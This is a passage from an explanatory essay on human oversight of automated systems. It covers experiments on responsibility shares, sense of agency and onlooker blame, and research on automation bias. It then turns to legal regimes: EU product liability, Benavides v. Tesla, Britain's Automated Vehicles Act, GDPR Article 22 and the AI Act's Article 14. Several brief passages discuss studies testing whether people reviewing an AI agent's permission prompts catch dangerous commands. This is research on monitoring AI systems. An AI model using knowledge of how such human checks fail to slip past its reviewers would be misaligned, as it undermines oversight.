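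The second experiment also included a machine with such a low threshold for flagging defects that it showed red for 80% of items, about half of which were fine. The model predicted that students would rely on it much less, with a share of 73%, and the observed share was 85%.

Felt contribution followed the observed share closely across the six combinations of student and machine in the two experiments, with a correlation of 0.94. This suggests, though from only six averages, that people can roughly tell when they are contributing more. They seem to judge this indirectly, since in Douer and Meyer's analysis students' ratings depended more on how good the machine seemed than on how much they had actually contributed. If so, a machine that looks better than it is could lead people to underestimate their own contribution.

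The students also rated how far a human using each machine "remains responsible" for the work. Weak students rated this 4.3 for the strong machine, although they rated their own contribution at only 2.5. The questions differed, so the ratings are not strictly comparable, but people may well think someone is responsible for work despite adding little to it.

Measuring responsibility shares in a real workplace would be harder. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), a proof-of-concept demonstration of the ResQu model, notes that many organisations have too few people in a given role for a systematic survey. One examiner's records may not help much either. In the insurance example, her share is about 5% if she departs from the advice once in 200 claims and 14% if she does so four times, and a difference of three claims could easily be chance.

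### The feeling of control

The sense of agency is the feeling of causing one's actions and their effects. Psychologists can measure it by asking people about it, or indirectly through intentional binding. This is the tendency to perceive the time between an action and its effect as shorter when the action is voluntary than when it is involuntary.

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used both methods at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA with 13 people who had no particular flying experience. In a simulator, each participant watched an aircraft follow its route until another aircraft got in the way. With the least automation, the participant chose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to engage it. Across the other conditions, the computer took over first the choice, then the setting as well, and finally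 the button press too.

Participants saw a message up to 2.25 seconds later showing whether they had avoided the other aircraft, and they estimated how long it had taken to appear. After every nine trials, they rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. Their ratings fell and the delay seemed longer with each increase in automation.

The three conditions in which participants pressed the button themselves provide the most informative comparison. The final action was the same in each, so participants felt less control because they had been less involved in the earlier steps. The fully automatic condition is harder to compare because participants had no button press to time from and used a light and a sound instead. Automation made no clear difference to the estimates at the shortest delay, 0.75 seconds.

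George and colleagues cite other studies in which the sense of agency declined as automation increased, so the general finding doesn't depend on 13 people alone. In the ONERA experiment, the sense of agency was also fairly accurate, since participants who did less felt that they had done less.

A designer can change how much control people feel without changing how much they have. *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency* reports that people felt more in control of an automated object when it responded to their actions in a way unrelated to the task. A car that clicked whenever the driver touched the wheel might have a similar effect, even if the touch didn't affect the steering. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* reports that a system's reliability also affects how much control people feel.

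The number of options also affects how much control people feel. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review, describes an experiment in which people felt the strongest sense of agency when they had the most alternatives and the weakest when they had only one. A ranked list of treatments may therefore make a doctor feel more in control than a single recommendation would, even if she always picks the treatment at the top.

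The same review describes an experiment in which people coerced into following orders had a weaker sense of agency than people who chose freely. Those who gave the orders also had a weaker sense of agency than when they acted themselves. If something similar happens when a supervisor instructs a machine, she may feel less responsible for actions she initiated.

It is less clear whether a weaker feeling of control makes people perform worse. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* mentions a weaker feeling of control as one proposed cause of people's trouble taking over from a machine, but Berberian and colleagues left the question to later research. In the Delft driving experiment, a stronger feeling of control went with slower reactions.

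### Whom onlookers blame

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and Levine (2020) report five studies of how people judge accidents they have only read about. In each story, a car kills a pedestrian. Some cars have a main driver and a backup who is supposed to correct the main driver's mistakes, and either can be a person or a machine.

When the main driver was on a safe course and the backup swerved into the pedestrian, only the backup had made a mistake, and people blamed it far more, whether it was a person or a machine. The stories in which the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the backup did nothing are more revealing. The table gives average ratings from the second study, on a scale from 0 to 100 that combines blame with causal responsibility. The ratings come from an earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle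 accidents* by Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018).

| Person's role | Rating for the person | Rating for the car or its maker |
|---|---|---|
| Only driver | 76 | 36 |
| Main driver, with a machine as backup | 73 | 49 |
| Backup for a machine | 70 | 60 |
| Passenger in a driverless car | 33 | 76 |

Adding a machine barely reduced the person's blame, while adding a person reduced the machine's blame a good deal. A different comparison in the first study showed the same pattern. A machine acting as the main driver scored 68 when its backup was another machine, but only 57 for the same behaviour when its backup was a person.

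The passenger's score of 33 seems to show that people blamed someone who had no control. Awad and colleagues suggest that people may think a passenger accepts some responsibility by getting into the car. But the maker of an ordinary car scored 36 when the car's human driver hit somebody, so part of both scores may reflect only how people use a 100-point scale.

Having the last chance to act did not reliably attract more blame when both made mistakes. It lowered the ratings by about 2 points in the first study and about 7 in the second, raised them by about 2 in the third, and had no clear effect in the other two. People seemed to care more about whether the backup was human than about who had the last chance to act.

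The extra blame for the person also varied widely. It was about 17 points in the first two studies and 11 in the fourth, which presented the stories as newspaper articles. The fifth study repeated the fourth with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, and the difference was less than 3 points. The direction was consistent, but the bias may be small among the general public.

These studies give some support to the idea of a moral crumple zone, because people blamed the human driver more than the machine for a mistake both had made. But either driver in the stories could have swerved, so the studies do not show how people would judge a driver who had only two seconds to react. Real news reports would also include details and opinions that the stories left out. Awad and Levine do not settle why people blame the machine less. One possibility they mention is that a voluntary human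 act seems a better explanation of an accident than a physical cause.

### When the measures disagree

Suppose a carmaker improves its steering software so that the driver of a partly automated car has to correct 1% of its decisions instead of 10%. If left and right turns are equally common and we treat the software's plan as advice, the driver's calculated share of the steering falls from 47% to 8%. She will probably also feel less in control. But if she and the car both fail to notice a pedestrian, onlookers may blame her nearly as much as if she had been driving alone.

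The measures give different results because they depend on different things. A person's calculated share of responsibility depends on how well the machine's behaviour predicts the outcome over many decisions. The feeling of control depends partly on cues such as a prompt response to a movement. Onlookers assign blame for a single accident according to who made a mistake. A driver's rare corrections could therefore save several lives a year without adding much to her calculated share, yet she could receive nearly all of the blame for an accident if she missed one correction.

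Measuring responsibility, felt control and blame doesn't directly show whether a person could have changed the outcome in time. A better test is to present known mistakes and count how many the person corrects, as Anthropic did when it showed testers dangerous commands. If attentive drivers catch 95% of the mistakes in a simulator, a driver who missed a similar one on the road should explain why, but if they catch only 5%, the explanation should come from the carmaker.

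### Whether accountability makes people more careful

Unfairly blaming operators might still be useful if the prospect of blame made them check the machine. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable made fewer errors, but trying to make pilots accountable in the same experiment had no significant effect on their performance. The pilots who felt accountable may have been more conscientious to begin with.

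Other experiments had more favourable results for some kinds of accountability. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, found that people who saw themselves as accountable for accuracy or overall performance were less prone to automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that making people accountable for either one reduced their errors, while accountability for other parts of the job did not. A likely reason is that being accountable for accuracy motivates people to check the instruments, while pressure to answer for speed discourages it.

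Accountability may help most when the automation is unreliable. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students tried to identify targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable.

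These findings are a weak basis for policy. Wilkins, in a thesis at Arizona State University, notes that there is little research on accountability between people and machines. Students in a laboratory also face much milder consequences than pilots or doctors do, so the experiments provide little evidence about the fear of losing a job.

The inspection experiment also suggests that people who have to justify their role may overrule a good machine just to show that they are contributing, which would raise their calculated share of responsibility and lower their accuracy. An employer can reduce this risk by giving them enough time to check the machine's advice and asking them to explain how they checked it, whether or not they followed it.

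## How law assigns responsibility in each mode

The law gives people duties because they can affect an outcome, and it sometimes makes someone pay for an outcome that nobody could have prevented. Statutes rarely name the five modes, but many legal rules depend on the facts that distinguish them: who was acting, who could step in, and how much time they had.

### Three ways to claim for one accident

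Suppose a company runs delivery robots on city pavements, each with a remote supervisor. Low sun blinds one robot's camera, and the robot knocks down a pedestrian, who loses £10,000 in wages and medical costs. Depending on the country, she may be able to claim in three ways.

| Basis of the claim | What she has to show | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Somebody who owed her a duty of care did not take reasonable care | The careless person or, more often, their employer |
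| Product liability | The robot was defective, and the defect injured her | The manufacturer |
| Operator's strict liability | The company's robot injured her | The company |

Control matters most in negligence claims. If the supervisor was watching a film, she was careless, but a court will not expect her to prevent a collision she had only half a second to notice. The company may also have been careless if it ignored earlier reports about low sun. In product liability, the pedestrian does not have to prove the manufacturer was careless. In practice, this can differ little from negligence, because American courts often judge a design by asking whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer.

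Under strict liability, the company pays even if the robot had no defect and everyone took care. Germany applies a rule of this kind to the keepers of cars. One reason for the rule is that the company cannot control any one of these accidents but can roughly control their number, because it decides how many robots to run. Suppose 1,000 robots cause five such accidents a year despite every reasonable precaution, and the accidents cost an average of £50 per robot. If the company has to pay that cost, it will buy another robot only if the robot earns enough to cover the extra £50, whereas it could ignore the cost if pedestrians bore it.

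The EU is about to widen the second route. Its new Product Liability Directive (EU 2024/2853) treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer that still controls a product through software updates can be liable for defects that those updates introduce. If an update in March made the robot's camera worse in low sun, the manufacturer could not defend itself by showing that the robot was not defective when it left the factory. Courts can also order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and will presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. These evidence rules should help most where a person and a machine shared control, since the manufacturer often has the only record of what each did.

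### A supervised car: Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the case led to the first federal jury verdict on a fatal accident involving Autopilot.

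In August 2025 the jury found McGee, the driver, 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the company and do not depend on its share of the fault. Tesla therefore owed about $243 million in total. McGee had already settled with the victims.

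Before the trial, Tesla argued that McGee was solely to blame. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reports why Judge Beth Bloom disagreed. McGee admitted that he had not been driving safely but testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. Bloom let the victims argue that Tesla had failed to warn drivers properly, partly because the risks might be hard to find in an owner's manual on the car's touchscreen. She dismissed the claims that this particular car was badly made and that Tesla had negligently misrepresented it.

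Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) describes two main arguments about the design: that drivers could use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and that the car did too little to make sure they were paying attention. Both arguments can hold even though McGee could have prevented the crash by looking up, unlike a driver who has two seconds to avoid a lorry. Tesla also pointed out that he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed. The jury could still hold Tesla partly responsible because a carmaker that relies on a driver to supervise the car can influence how likely the driver is to do so.

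The verdict may help bystanders much more than drivers. Most people killed in crashes involving Autopilot have been the drivers themselves, and in most American states a driver who was 67% at fault would recover nothing from Tesla. In a state that only reduces damages by the driver's share of the fault, she would recover $330,000 on losses of $1 million.

Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber objects to a legal duty to install safety features that are not standard in the industry. In Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), a lawyer for the group argues that punishing Tesla has no legal basis when the driver was primarily responsible. Punitive damages depend on Tesla's own conduct,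 however, which weakens this argument. The appeal court could still decide that Tesla's conduct was not bad enough to justify the $200 million, and cut that award while leaving the 33% share in place.

### Britain's user-in-charge

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* divides responsibility in advance. It creates the role of "user-in-charge", a person who sits where she could control a self-driving car but is not controlling it. She is not criminally liable for how the car drives while its authorised self-driving feature is on.

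The immunity applies only to cars that the government has authorised as self-driving. Part 1 of the Act requires such a car to be able to travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in case they need to step in immediately. A level 2 car fails this test because its driver has to watch the road. The law therefore distinguishes supervisory control, where the driver remains responsible, from traded control, where the car has to alert her to take over.

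The car issues a "transition demand" for her to take control. The Act does not fix how long she gets, but the period must be long enough for her to prepare and take control, and the car must keep driving safely until it ends. Suppose the period is ten seconds.

| What happens | Does the immunity protect her? |
|---|---|
| The car runs a red light while driving itself | Yes |
| The car runs a red light four seconds after the demand | Yes |
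| She ignores the demand, and the car runs a red light after twelve seconds | No, unless the car failed in its duty to deal safely with her not taking over |
| She takes over in time but cannot avoid a collision the car has set up | Yes, if she drives as a careful and competent driver would |
| She is drunk | Not for offences that concern her own condition |
| She has tampered with the car so that it drives itself outside its authorised area | No |

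The third row is the most original part of the scheme. A driver who has fallen asleep may sleep through any warning, so the car needs a safe response of its own, such as stopping. If it has none, legal responsibility does not automatically return to her.

However, she has to prove that she was the user-in-charge and, in most cases, that the transition period had not ended. The evidence will usually be in the car's records. The Act allows the government to require companies to share data with public authorities and insurers, but a driver facing prosecution will need that data too.

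Responsibility for how the car drives passes to an "authorised self-driving entity", often the manufacturer, which must ensure that the car continues to meet the standard of the self-driving test. The government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation if the car commits a traffic infraction. For journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems. The immunity covers only offences, so accident victims still need compensation. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability* explains that insurers provide it under an earlier Act, passed in 2018.

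None of this protects British drivers yet. Full implementation is expected in the second half of 2027, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. Permits for driverless passenger services have been available since 15 May 2026, but London's first paid robotaxi service, which Uber and Wayve launched on 3 September, did not use one. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that the cars have ordinary private hire licences, so a driver must be ready to intervene and remains legally responsible even while software drives. Removing the driver would require a government permit and, according to the London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), Transport for London's consent.

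The scheme's restrictions on advertising terms will take effect sooner. From 7 January 2027, companies will not be allowed to advertise driver-assistance systems to British customers as "self-driving", "autonomous" or "driverless", according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). "Autopilot" is not a protected term, but a separate offence covers marketing that is likely to make people think a car can safely drive itself when the government has not approved it as self-driving.

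### When advice counts as a decision

A bank that refuses a loan because of a computer's score may say that its staff made the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It allows them only in certain cases, such as when the person explicitly consents, and usually gives the person a right to human review.

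The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The German credit agency SCHUFA produced a credit score for a woman, and a bank then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract.

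Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the ruling gives the agency, not only the lender, duties under Article 22. Without the ruling, the applicant might have had nobody to question, because the agency could say that it had decided nothing and the lender could say that it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

The ruling leaves open how strong the influence has to be. If a bank refuses 990 of every 1,000 applicants with low scores, it probably draws strongly on the scores. If it refuses 600 after reading their payslips and bank statements, the answer is less clear. As the insurance examiner example showed, the refusal rate alone cannot establish how strongly the bank draws on the scores. The agency may not know how the bank uses the score, although its own legal position depends on this.

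Under the ruling, a bank cannot turn an automated decision into a human one just by having someone sign it. Legally, whether a decision is automated depends on how the bank uses the advice, so a formally advisory process can count as automated.

### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The GDPR restricts certain decisions, whereas the EU's AI Act sets requirements for the systems that help to make them. The Act's current provision on human oversight (European Commission, *Article 14*) applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those used to assess job applicants or creditworthiness. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively.

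Under Article 14, the overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. These requirements cover much of what Sterz and colleagues mean by causal power and epistemic access, but Article 14 does not specify how much time the overseer should have for each case. A regulator could argue that nobody can oversee a system effectively in five seconds, but an explicit time requirement would be easier to enforce.

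For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical traits, the law requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. It allows exceptions for the police and border authorities. Two checks may help if they are independent, but two-person crews in the flight-simulator experiments were as prone to automation bias as people working alone.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for concentrating on providers, because automation bias also depends on the setting in which people use a system. A provider can explain the danger in a manual, but the employer decides whether an overseer reviews 20 cases a day or 200. Article 26 of the Act does require employers and other users to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. How much this helps will depend largely on whether regulators count enough time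 as part of that support.

Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. It was due to apply to many systems from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this in July, citing delays in preparing technical standards and national authorities. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

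### Human judgement in weapons

American military policy requires human judgement but not necessarily a human who can stop an attack. The Department of Defense revised Directive 3000.09 in 2023 but kept the 2012 requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might exercise that judgement by choosing the area, the hours and the kind of target, and then launch a weapon that nobody can recall. The attack would be under automatic control but could still comply with the policy.

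The directive adds earlier checks by requiring senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The people who authorise or operate these weapons must take appropriate care and obey the law of war. But the directive is an internal policy, so the department can change it, and it does not give victims a right to compensation.

International criminal law links responsibility to control more directly. Under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, a commander can be responsible for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The rule applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime, which a machine cannot do, so prosecutors would probably have to rely on the commander's own knowledge and intent. This is a legal version of the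 problem Sparrow raised in 2007.

The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) reports that governments meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November to start developing rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to write the text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. A rule requiring a human decision before each attack would not have been enough in Minab if, as Petraeus believes, a human made the final decision there.

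### The human as a formality

Ben Green makes the best-known case against relying on human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. Worse, the promise of oversight can make a faulty system seem acceptable and let the agency and its supplier avoid accountability. A town that would never let a computer cut off someone's benefits on its own might allow it if an official has to approve each decision, even if the official approves every one.

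Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) add in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* that the law does not distinguish enough between kinds of human involvement. They describe three, using the example of a program that plans a driver's route. With trivial monitoring, the program offers one route, which the driver can accept or reject. With endpoint action, it offers several and she chooses one. With involved interaction, it consults her throughout, for instance on when to travel and how often to stop. They argue that European and British law should encourage involved interaction, because the questions show the driver what the program is doing and let her correct it early.

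Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that the more often the person and the machine respond to each other, the harder it is to say whose contribution caused the harm, and they call this trade-off unavoidable. Good records would reduce the difficulty but, as with blended steering, might not remove it. Requiring more interaction could also worsen performance on fast tasks, and a bored official can still answer every question carelessly.

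Chiodo and colleagues' main example of scapegoating is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision but kept misclassifying her, and it warned its operator only 0.2 seconds before impact. Prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber, which settled with members of the victim's family. Chiodo and colleagues note that the operator had been looking down for about six seconds, allegedly at a phone. An attentive driver might well have had time to brake, so the operator was not blameless. But the car had driven itself for 19 minutes without giving the operator anything to do, and investigators criticised Uber's safety culture. Charging the operator was less unfair than largely leaving the company's choices out of the criminal case.

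For cases where nobody can separate the contributions, Chiodo and colleagues suggest learning from British asbestos claims. Some workers developed a fatal cancer after several employers had exposed them to asbestos, and nobody could tell whose fibres had caused it. In 2006 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, divided liability according to each employer's share of the exposure. If an employer responsible for half the exposure had gone bankrupt, the worker's family lost half of the compensation. Within months, Parliament changed the rule for this cancer so that a family could claim the full amount from any one of the employers. A similar rule for shared control would let a victim recover everything from the carmaker without having to establish who did what. The carmaker could then argue with the driver's insurer about their shares.

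Supporters of human oversight can reply that recent laws increasingly put duties on the organisations that build or run automated systems. Article 14 requires providers to make oversight possible, the SCHUFA ruling puts duties on the agency that calculates the score, and Britain's immunity will protect the person in the driving seat. These rules give prosecutors other parties to consider besides the person nearest the machine, but don't guarantee that prosecutors will consider them.

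There is also evidence that people can catch a machine's mistakes in ordinary work. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied county staff in the US who decided which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A computer gave each report a risk score, and a technical fault made some scores wrong. The staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even though overruling the computer could require a supervisor's approval. They had information of their own, including what the caller had said, while the testers approving an AI agent's commands mostly lacked independent information.

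The fault was an accident and the staff did not catch every error, so the study cannot show how well review works elsewhere, but it does suggest that Green's conclusion is too general. Green himself would let an agency rely on human oversight if it first showed evidence that the oversight works and the public could examine that evidence. The county could have met at least the first condition, but a company that relied on the permission prompts in Anthropic's study would have had great difficulty doing so.
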